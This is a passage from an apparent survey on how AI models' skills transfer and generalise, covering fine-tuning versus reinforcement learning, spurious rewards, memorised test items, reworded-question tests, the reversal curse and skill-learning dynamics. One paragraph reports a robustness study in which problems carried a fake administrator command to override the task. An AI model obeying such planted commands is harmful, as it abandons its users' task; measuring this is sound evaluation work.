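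Where training on one task does improve another, the model may have learned a way of working that applies to both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems while letting it write and run short programs. It then scored 73.6% on questions from many other subjects, compared with 60.4% for the standard instruction-tuned version without the tool and 52.3% with it. Training led the model to use the tool more and give shorter answers in physics, business, philosophy and biology, as it did in mathematics. The skill of running a program can apply to all these subjects, even if they have no knowledge in common.

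### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The training method also affects transfer. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the AI model learns to reproduce solutions from another source, often a stronger AI model. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own solutions and receives only a score for each.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using the same mathematics problems for both. For fine-tuning, they used correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

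| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both greatly improved mathematics, but fine-tuning worsened programming and instruction following, while reinforcement learning maintained or improved both. An evaluator who tested only mathematics would have missed this difference.

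Huan and colleagues calculate a transfer index by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the four other reasoning tests, they report an index of 79.6% for reinforcement learning and 68.6% for fine-tuning. Most of this comes from ACPBench, where the starting score was so low that fine-tuning produced a relative gain of 541%. Without ACPBench, the index calculated from the published scores is about 15% for reinforcement learning and about zero for fine-tuning.

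It is less clear why fine-tuning does more damage. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) follow the same recipe. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 50 times higher for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both changed about 98% of the parameters, by similar total amounts, so larger changes are probably not the main cause. A better explanation may be that fine-tuning pulls an AI model towards a way of writing that isn't its own. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on solutions from the same Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on many but improved on some. They also found that reinforcement learning caused some forgetting, though less than fine-tuning.

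Bai and colleagues tried to break "reasoning" into five parts: calculation, listing all the cases, simulating a process, recalling facts, and finding errors in a flawed solution. Reinforcement learning on mathematics kept the five fairly balanced. Fine-tuning on mathematics roughly tripled a 4-billion-parameter AI model's score for finding errors but lowered its scores for listing cases and simulation. If these parts can move in opposite directions, "reasoning" is too broad to be a single skill. The tripled score is weaker evidence than it looks, because passing an error-finding item required the model to check its work explicitly as well as get the answer right, and it could have picked up the habit of writing out checks from the solutions it copied.

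### Combining skills practised separately

An AI model that has two skills may still fail to combine them. A model that succeeds at each of two independent steps 69% of the time should complete both 48% of the time. *OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could combine pairs of mathematical skills. After reinforcement learning on the two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but the improvement almost never carried over to problems that needed both.

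*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on what is missing. The problems use arithmetic in a finite field, such as the numbers 0 to 6 with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 7. The two basic skills are evaluation and inversion. Evaluation means calculating a formula's output. For example, 3x + 2 at x = 4 is 14, which becomes 0. Inversion means finding the input that gives a known output. For example, 3x + 2 = 1 has the solution x = 2, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1. A composition problem chains such steps. For example, a two-step problem could be to calculate y = 3 × 4 + 2, which is 0, and then find the x for which 5x + 1 = y, which is 4.

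The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to prepare two versions of an AI model. Both learned the basic skills, but only one was also trained on two-part compositions. Both versions then received reinforcement learning on compositions of three to five parts. The version already trained on two-part compositions improved substantially on the longer ones, while the other did not improve at all.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs the AI model to succeed occasionally. Suppose a model completes a chain once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem. On 98% of the problems, all 16 attempts fail and get the same mark, so training cannot favour one attempt over another. *Select and Improve* acknowledges a conflict with an earlier experiment, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The two results would be compatible if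 the model in the earlier experiment sometimes succeeded by luck at the start.

Learning to combine some skills can help an AI model combine others. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned AI models on short texts that each displayed one to three language skills. The models got better at combining four or five skills, including skills absent from the training texts. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. AI models trained on pairs of linked problems were more accurate on chains of three than those trained on single problems: 69.4% versus 40.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78.4% versus 58.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on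 the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

How well AI models combine skills also depends on the structure of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), which splits into two equal halves, or 30 as 3 × (5 + (7 − 2)), where each step needs the result of the one nested to its right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with arrangements they had never practised, but they remained weak at arrangements like the second.

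These results are a problem for cognitive diagnosis models such as DINA. If combining skills is itself a skill, the Q-matrix needs an entry for it.

### Bringing out an ability or creating one

An AI model's score can rise after training even if the model has learned nothing new. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems but gives a third of its correct answers in a form the checker can't read, so it scores 40%. Training on any subject that rewards readable answers could raise its score to 60%, even if that subject has nothing else in common with the problems. Yang and colleagues' results in mathematics look much like this, with all four copies starting at around 40% and finishing between 58% and 66%.

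The most striking evidence for this objection comes from spurious rewards, which are unrelated to whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Dividing the first gain by the second, as for a transfer ratio, gives 0.74, slightly higher than the 0.71 from puzzles to mathematics in Yang and colleagues' table. The two ratios come from different AI models, but they show that a high ratio alone is weak evidence of a shared skill.

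Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. Qwen may have seen the older test in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, which is a reason for caution about the many transfer studies that use Qwen3 models.

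Prompt format is another explanation for the gains from training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that wrapping questions in the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of the Qwen base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise notes that small changes to the prompt can substantially shift the scores of Qwen's mathematics models before training. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gains each explanation accounts for.

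Researchers can look for abilities that were present before training by giving the original AI model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@N* is the share of problems that an AI model solves at least once in N attempts. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, training most often raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. The AI model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, while other solutions became too rare to find in 1,024 attempts.

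On BoxNet, however, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, mathematics training raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared solution strategies on 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the new answers used a strategy absent from the original 16. Some of these strategies may already have been available to the original model, because a strategy it used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time.

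### Controls that separate the two

*Format-only training* rewards complete, readable answers whether or not they are right. Adding it as a row in the transfer table shows how much of each gain needs no knowledge of the training subject. For example, mathematics training raised the logic score of Yang and colleagues' model from 21.3% to 30.3%. If format-only training had raised it to 28%, only 2.3 of the nine points could be attributed to mathematics training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues addressed format less directly. They trained each copy until its accuracy stopped rising, so that it had time to learn the format, and repeated the experiment with a larger model that followed instructions better from the start. These steps make it less likely that format explains the differences between domains, but they don't measure how much format contributed.

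A row for random rewards can reveal other habits that training might bring out, such as writing solutions in the style of computer code. This row needs to use the same AI model as the rest of the table because the effect of random rewards varies so much between models.

*Unfamiliar synthetic tasks* reduce the chance that the AI model learned the answers or the method in pretraining. Zebra puzzles are useful for this because researchers can generate new ones, and training on mathematics does little to improve performance on them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained AI models on all six domains, and these models solved zebra puzzles that the original Qwen models did not solve even with many attempts. But the original models may have seen other zebra puzzles in pretraining, and researchers who can't see the pretraining data can only guess how familiar this kind of puzzle was.

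*Known pretraining data* removes that uncertainty. The developers of OLMo-2 publish its training data, and researchers can compare versions saved at different stages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two such versions on identical answers with random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another test, researchers replaced the mathematics problems with random text. Training had sharply different effects depending on whether the text followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can bring out behaviour that the AI model learned earlier.

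An experiment could combine these controls. Researchers would train a small AI model from scratch on known text, invent two families of task that the text does not contain, and check that the model fails at the second family even in a thousand attempts. They would then train one copy of the model on the first family, another on format alone, and a third with random rewards. If only the copy trained on the first family began to solve tasks from the second family, it would have acquired something that both families use.

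## Changed questions: does success carry over to close variants?

Anyone who can send questions to an AI model can test its consistency without training it. The evaluator takes an item the model has passed, changes a detail that should not affect the skill required, and asks again. A model that used the skill the first time should usually succeed again, while one that only remembered the answer may fail.

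Suppose the original item is "Mia buys 4 notebooks at $3 each and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?"

| Change | New version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $8 |
| Name | Omar buys the notebooks | $8 |
| Numbers | 5 notebooks | $5 |
| Order | The $20 note comes first in the text | $8 |
| Irrelevant detail | Two of the notebooks are red | $8 |
| Direction | The change is $8; how many notebooks did she buy? | 4 |
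| Premise | The notebooks are free today | $20 |

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) covers tests built on most of these changes. Changing a name, a number or the order leaves the method the same. Reversing a question swaps the known and unknown quantities, which may require a different skill, as the backward circle exercises did for students. Failing a reversed question is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than failing after one of the other changes.

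Making the notebooks free tests for the opposite mistake, in which an AI model keeps an answer that no longer fits. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports such mistakes in moral judgements. It compared two descriptions that differed by one word. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but four older AI models mostly rated the two as equally moral.

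### Inconsistency or chance?

An AI model may pass the original question and fail its variant by luck. If it has an independent 80% chance of passing each, the two results will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Suppose the evaluator asks an AI model the original question and a variant ten times each, and the model passes the original nine times and the variant three times. If the 12 passes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, they would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time, so the variant is probably harder for this model. But an evaluator who tries 50 variants could easily find one such split by chance. She should collect new answers to that variant before concluding that it is harder.

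### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known variant test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K set into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The team gave the resulting 50 tests of 100 questions to 25 AI models. Scores on the best and worst tests differed by more than 12% for Gemma2-9B and around 15% for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did better on the original problems than on the typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't lowered them by up to 65%. The team hypothesised that AI models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

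The gaps between tests are weak evidence that AI models are especially sensitive to names or numbers. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 18 points apart. Random slips could therefore produce gaps as large as those observed.

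*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the drop from original to variant was less widespread than the first study implied. It retested 20 of the AI models, all with public weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters, using a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. The change was significant for only eight. That is still far more than the one that chance would produce, and with only 100 original problems the test could have missed real drops in the other twelve.

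Długosz and colleagues also noticed that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they controlled for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight cases. For the AI model phi-2, the drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the sums itself, so its errors were probably in the arithmetic rather than the method. It is also less striking that so many AI models did worse on the variants, since they all faced the same harder arithmetic.

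In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) built 4,473 variants of the same 100 problems, graded each by how much it changed the text, and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small Phi-4-mini. The stronger AI models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and new layouts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped with irrelevant context. All four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as a fake administrator command to override the task. They also tended to calculate an answer when a problem had an impossible premise.

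Resisting a false command and spotting an impossible premise are arguably separate skills from arithmetic. When the changes left the arithmetic the same, the stronger AI models performed much as they would if arithmetic were a coherent skill. None of the four models is close to the current frontier, and surface changes to school arithmetic probably affect frontier models even less.

### Memorised test items

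Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that one reason for the better scores on the original problems was *contamination*, the presence of test items, often with their answers, in the training data. A model that has memorised an item can pass it without being able to pass any other, so memorised items are the clearest case of isolated success.

Fresh items expose this. Suppose an AI model scores 90% on a public test and 75% on new items of the same difficulty. If it always passes memorised items and has a 75% chance on the others, the memorised share m satisfies

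0.90 = m + (1 − m) × 0.75,

so m = 0.6. A gap of 15 points would mean that the AI model had memorised three-fifths of the test. The estimate depends on the new items being equally hard, which is why the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic matter.

Evaluators can get fresh items by using material written after the AI model's training data ends, as Mancoridis and colleagues did for one task with poems from later competitions. Evaluators can also generate items from templates and replace any that leak. A fixed list of variants can't be renewed in this way. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) points out that one successor to GSM-Symbolic consists of translated questions with no templates behind them, so it can leak like any other test. Even with templates, a developer can train on thousands of problems generated in the same way, and success then shows a skill that covers the template but perhaps nothing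 wider.

Wrong answers can show when a model is repeating a memorised solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 AI models on well-known logic puzzles and on altered versions. The best models were almost perfect on the familiar puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones, where they often gave the original solution. In the notebook example, a model that answers "$8" when the notebooks are free has probably also given the original answer, since an arithmetic slip would rarely produce exactly that number.

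### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wanted fresh items that were unlikely to be near copies of old ones. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, they described invented languages whose rules go against the usual patterns of text, gave no examples, and asked AI models to write in them. They ran each task 50 times per model, and most tasks had three wordings.

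In one group of tasks, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was told to write an ordinary English story, these pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical story. When the pairs were described as the building blocks of a new language and GPT-4o was told to write a story in that language, they made up 57%. Both prompts listed the pairs, so merely seeing them can't explain the difference. Other tasks required a second, marked verb in every sentence, or translation under several unfamiliar rules at once. In the hardest translation task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, but some AI models produced it exactly.

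These preliminary results are strong evidence against the pure item-level position, since there was nothing similar to remember. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But they counted any systematic movement towards the rule as success. An AI model that follows a new rule in only some sentences would pass, so the study provides little evidence about consistency. Llama, tested without instruction training, used the rare pairs about as little when told to write in the new language as when told to write in English.

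### The reversal curse

Knowledge of facts gives a stricter test, because one fact should be enough to answer questions in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time, even though they accepted a correct answer in any of ten attempts. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

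Text that starts from the parent is rarer, so this gap might only reflect less training in that direction. The team therefore invented facts, such as the composer of a fictitious work, and trained GPT-3 on them in one direction. GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the description came first in training, but 0% of the time when the name came first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help. AI models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they had the skill but could not apply it to what they had learned in training.

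Newer AI models still show a gap between the two directions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It asked about each fact in the order of the Wikipedia text and in reverse, using two wordings, and collected eight answers to every question. The models generally had more trouble with the reverse questions.

The strongest AI models failed mostly for reasons other than missing knowledge. Given the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts. But without writing out their reasoning first, they could not reliably answer both the direct and the reverse question for 25% to 33% of them. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. When AI models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they held but could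 not recall directly.

An AI model that recalls a fact correctly in both directions may have stored each direction as a separate memory. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of this when they studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. Reasoning can also help a model get around the reversal curse. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes an AI model that recalls a candidate's description and checks whether it matches the question. This improved the model's results on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, but it still did worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

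### Defining a concept and using it

In the Potemkin study by Mancoridis and colleagues, AI models could usually define a concept but often failed to produce or edit an example of it. They also misjudged whether a given example fitted the concept about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One possible explanation is that an AI model has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like a student who always gives haikus the same wrong number of syllables. Another is that it has no stable idea of the concept. To tell these apart, the team asked each model to write an example or a non-example, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it had written. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, although it had failed 39% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example.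 Its mistakes look more like the result of a consistent misunderstanding, which an evaluator could hope to predict.

In a second, automated test, each AI model wrote new questions on a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. The results are harder to interpret because a slip in answering or grading also counts as a failure, even if the model understands the concept. Claude 3.5 had the lowest failure rate of the nine models despite its poor result in the first test, so the two tests are unlikely to measure the same weakness.

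The study's largest gap is that it did not give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but someone who can define a Shakespearean sonnet may still write a bad one.

### People also fail on reworded problems

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 AI models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. People chose the right completion 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

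Changing one word was often enough to cause errors. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and AI models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, many people and many models miss that it gets colder. People were also better at working out directions relative to a distant city than to a nearby painting, although the reasoning is the same. Participants in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again (a correlation of 0.60), so lapses of attention don't fully explain the errors. Some may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous story, as the researchers acknowledge.

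So failing a variant doesn't by itself show that an AI model lacks a skill, unless people who fail in the same way lack it too. The comparison with people is less useful for predicting where AI models will fail. Gemma 4 12B, whose errors most resembled people's, was right only 61% of the time, and the most accurate models' errors were less like people's. Evaluators who rely on their sense of what confuses people may therefore be worst at predicting the failures of the strongest models.

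### Uneven across skills or within them

Morris and colleagues propose measuring how jagged, or uneven, an AI model's abilities are relative to people's. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score, divide by the human standard deviation, and cap the result at, say, 3 in either direction. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. They illustrate it with competition mathematics and visual puzzles.

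| AI model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer AI model is both smoother and better, but the mathematics test left little room for a higher score, since a perfect score would give only 2.50. The cap has a similar effect, because an AI model more than three standard deviations above people on every task would have an index of 0, however uneven it was.

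The index also measures only unevenness across skills. If people find algebra and geometry equally hard, an AI model that solves every algebra problem and no geometry problems has a high index, while one that solves a haphazard half of each has an index of 0. Yet the first model has a coherent skill, and a user could learn from a few questions what to trust it with. The second is unpredictable, and only testing it on variants within each subject would reveal this.

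Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes unevenness of this second kind mathematically. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI model knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a),

which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 2 it reaches 0.5, and in a gap of length 8 it reaches 2.

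Suppose the gaps between the points an AI model knows alternate between 2 and 8. The average gap is 5, but a randomly chosen task has an 80% chance of falling in a long one, so the average gap a user encounters is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. If a better model knows twice as many points, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4, and the two averages fall to 2.5 and 3.4. Errors become smaller, but 80% of users' tasks still fall in the longer gaps. Gans concludes that benchmark averages can make an AI model look safer than it is in use. That holds for a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight, but one that sampled users' tasks at random would give 6.8 in the first example.

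Gans assumes this landscape and does not test it. His AI model has no skills in the sense used here, because it succeeds less often the further a question is from a known answer, much as the item-level view predicts. A skill would make it reliable across a whole class of tasks, however different they looked.

Showing that a skill is uneven requires repeated answers to the same question, because results can vary between questions by chance. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for as many different ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions, and stopped each list at the first repetitive or incoherent idea. The length of stronger models' lists varied more from question to question, which the researchers take as a sign of jaggedness. But if every new idea carried the same small risk of ending the list, list lengths would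 have a standard deviation about as large as their average. Models with longer lists would then vary more even if each were equally creative on every question.

### What people infer from one answer

Users rarely test variants. They see an AI model answer a question or two, then decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to make such decisions the *human generalization function*. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an AI model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate.

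People did not change their estimate for most random pairs of questions. A small language model trained on the survey predicted the changes they did make fairly well (an AUC of 0.81). The model predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones.

A more capable AI model can be less reliable in use if its successes mislead people about what else it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it answer multivariable questions correctly and trusts it with all three subjects. If this user asks about each subject equally often, the second model is right two-thirds of the time, while the first is right every time.

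The team used the predicted expectations to score eight AI models on how well people would judge where each model succeeds. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for users who rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong. For users who require 99% confidence, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. GPT-4 may not really be the worst for these users, because the highest score was only 0.392 and the scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, but the loss of its large lead is clearer.

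People may make such misjudgements because they expect an AI model's misunderstandings to resemble their own, according to the Potemkin study, which Vafa and Mullainathan later co-wrote. Experience may correct this expectation only slowly, because in Gans's model users need many trials to learn where an AI model is reliable if tasks differ in many ways. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing an AI model's measured strengths with those its users perceive. Doing so with current AI models would show whether people now judge them better than they judged GPT-4.

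## How abilities form during training and inside the network

Tests with changed questions examine an AI model after its training has ended. Some developers also publish *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Testing these in order is the closest equivalent to reading a student's practice record, and it can show whether abilities develop item by item or in larger pieces.

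### A practice record for a network

To run the learning-curve test on a network, an analyst would write a training corpus in which she knows which skill each example needs. An invented language would do, with one rule for plurals and another for past tenses. For each checkpoint, she would count how often the network had met each rule and how often it had met each test item. She could then fit a variant of the additive factors model:

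ln( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) ) = βₖ + γₖ ln(1 + Tₖ) + δ ln(1 + nⱼ).

Here pⱼ is the chance of success on item j, Tₖ is the number of training examples that used skill k, and nⱼ is the number that contained item j or a near copy. The logarithms keep counts in the millions manageable. If the network learns items one at a time, γ is zero, and it keeps failing on new words however many other plurals were in its training data. If it learns the rule, success on new words rises with Tₖ.

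All the counts grow together during training, so a rise could also come from general improvement. She would therefore need two training runs with different mixtures of text. Suppose plurals make up 4% of one corpus and 1% of the other. If ability depends on practice with the rule, the network should be about as good at plurals after 1 billion words of the richer corpus as after 4 billion words of the poorer one. If it depends only on the total amount of training, the network should do equally well after 1 billion words of either.

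No published study appears to have fitted a knowledge-tracing model to a network's own training in this way. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a similar method, fitting DINA to an AI model's answers before and after further training on machine-written data. Skills that were already strong tended to get stronger, while weak ones often improved little or got worse. But the study compares snapshots and doesn't count how often each skill was practised. Even with those counts, the fit would probably be loose, because the skills in *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025) fit the expected curve with an R² of only 0.21, even for students learning to program.

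### Smooth progress from separate pieces

When researchers train a network on artificial puzzles, they know how often it has been trained on each skill. One common puzzle is *sparse parity*, in which the network receives a string of random ones and zeros and has to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions, such as the second and seventh, is odd. Researchers don't tell it which positions matter. Each set of positions is a separate skill. If the strings are long, a given test string almost certainly didn't appear in training, so memorising answers doesn't help.

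Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trained small networks on 500 such puzzles at once, with each example marked to identify its puzzle. Puzzle number i appeared with a probability proportional to i^−1.4. In a million examples, the most common puzzle would appear about 345,000 times, the hundredth about 550 times and the last about 57 times. Each puzzle had a rough threshold of training data, below which networks failed at it and above which they solved it. Networks trained on more data solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency.

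Here, error clearly fell by skill. But the puzzles are separate by design, so the experiment shows only that networks can learn in this way. The *quantization hypothesis* extends the idea to language. It holds that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks, that networks learn the most useful units first, and that the units' frequencies follow a power law. If unit k is useful in a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), and the network has learned the first n units, the avoidable error that remains is proportional to

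Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n, which is roughly n^−α / α.

With α = 0.4, as in the puzzles, doubling the number of units cuts the remaining error by about 24%. Each new unit changes the total so little that the overall curve looks smooth. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this effect with 64 parity puzzles in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. The average error took 22.6 times as long to drop as the error on a typical single puzzle. Puzzles that appeared more often were usually learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

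The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked how the errors of language models changed with model size on about 10 million tokens (words and word fragments). The error dropped suddenly at one size on a few tokens but fell at several sizes on most, which the team attributes to these tokens depending on several units. That may be right, but a hypothesis that can explain both sudden and gradual improvement is hard to refute with such curves. The team also automatically grouped predictions into candidate units and found that the frequencies of these units roughly followed the expected power law, a result it calls tentative.

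### Why exposure counts are not enough

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time it takes to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They trained a network on two parity puzzles, one appearing a tenth as often as the other. The rarer puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times, so the network needed about a fifth as many exposures to it. Rapid progress on the rarer puzzle began only after the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern the researchers named the *Domino effect*.

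The explanation uses three simplified models of training. In the *Geometry model*, each skill is a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and the skill improves as training moves the parameters in that direction. With many optimisers, the procedures that adjust parameters, each adjustment depends mostly on whether an example pushes a parameter up or down, and less on how strongly. As a result, a common skill determines nearly every adjustment until the network has learned it.

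The *Resource model* drops the geometry and treats skills as competitors for a limited capacity to learn. If uᵢ is the share of skill i still to be learned and pᵢ is its frequency, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for wasted capacity. Take two skills with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and no waste. By the time the network has learned 95% of the common skill, it has learned 28% of the rare one. The rare skill then gets nearly all the capacity and reaches 95% after only 1.6 times as long as the common one took, with less than a fifth as many exposures.

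The *Domino model* is the extreme case, in which frequencies differ so much that the network learns one skill at a time and spends equally long on each. Real training seems to fall between this model and the quantization account. When Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-puzzle experiment with several optimiser settings, error under the best settings fell at a rate between the rates that the two accounts predict.

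This complicates the learning-curve test. The additive factors model assumes that a practice opportunity has the same effect whatever else the student is studying. In these networks, an exposure to a rare skill does little while the network is still learning common ones and much more afterwards. An analyst who ignored this could mistake a delayed skill for one that practice doesn't improve.

Dependencies between skills also affect learning time. In another experiment, two puzzles each used two positions in the string, and a third used all four of those positions. The network could solve the third by combining the answers to the first two, and it learned the third soon after them. When the third puzzle used four unrelated positions instead, the network took much longer to learn it. The puzzles were equally frequent and the two versions of the third had the same form, so the difference must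 come from the overlap with the first two. It is less clear whether the network reused the two answers or only learned which positions to attend to.

Minniti and colleagues combine frequency and dependency in one rule. A network tends to learn next the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, where difficulty depends on the skills it has already learned. Suppose one skill appears in 4% of examples and has a difficulty of 8, while another appears in 3% and has a difficulty of 2. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, so the network tends to learn the rarer skill first. If learning it lowers the more common skill's difficulty from 8 to 2, the more common skill's ratio rises to 2.

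Tasks that need several skills can therefore improve in steps. In one of Minniti and colleagues' puzzles, error levelled off at almost exactly the level expected of a network that knew only one of two required parts, then fell sharply when the network learned the other. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) mathematically derives similar plateaus for AI models of increasing size when a task needs skills at several levels. A flat stretch in a learning curve is weak evidence that an ability has reached its limit.

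### The order in which language models learn

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in real language models. They tested models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. The tests included 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed 80%.

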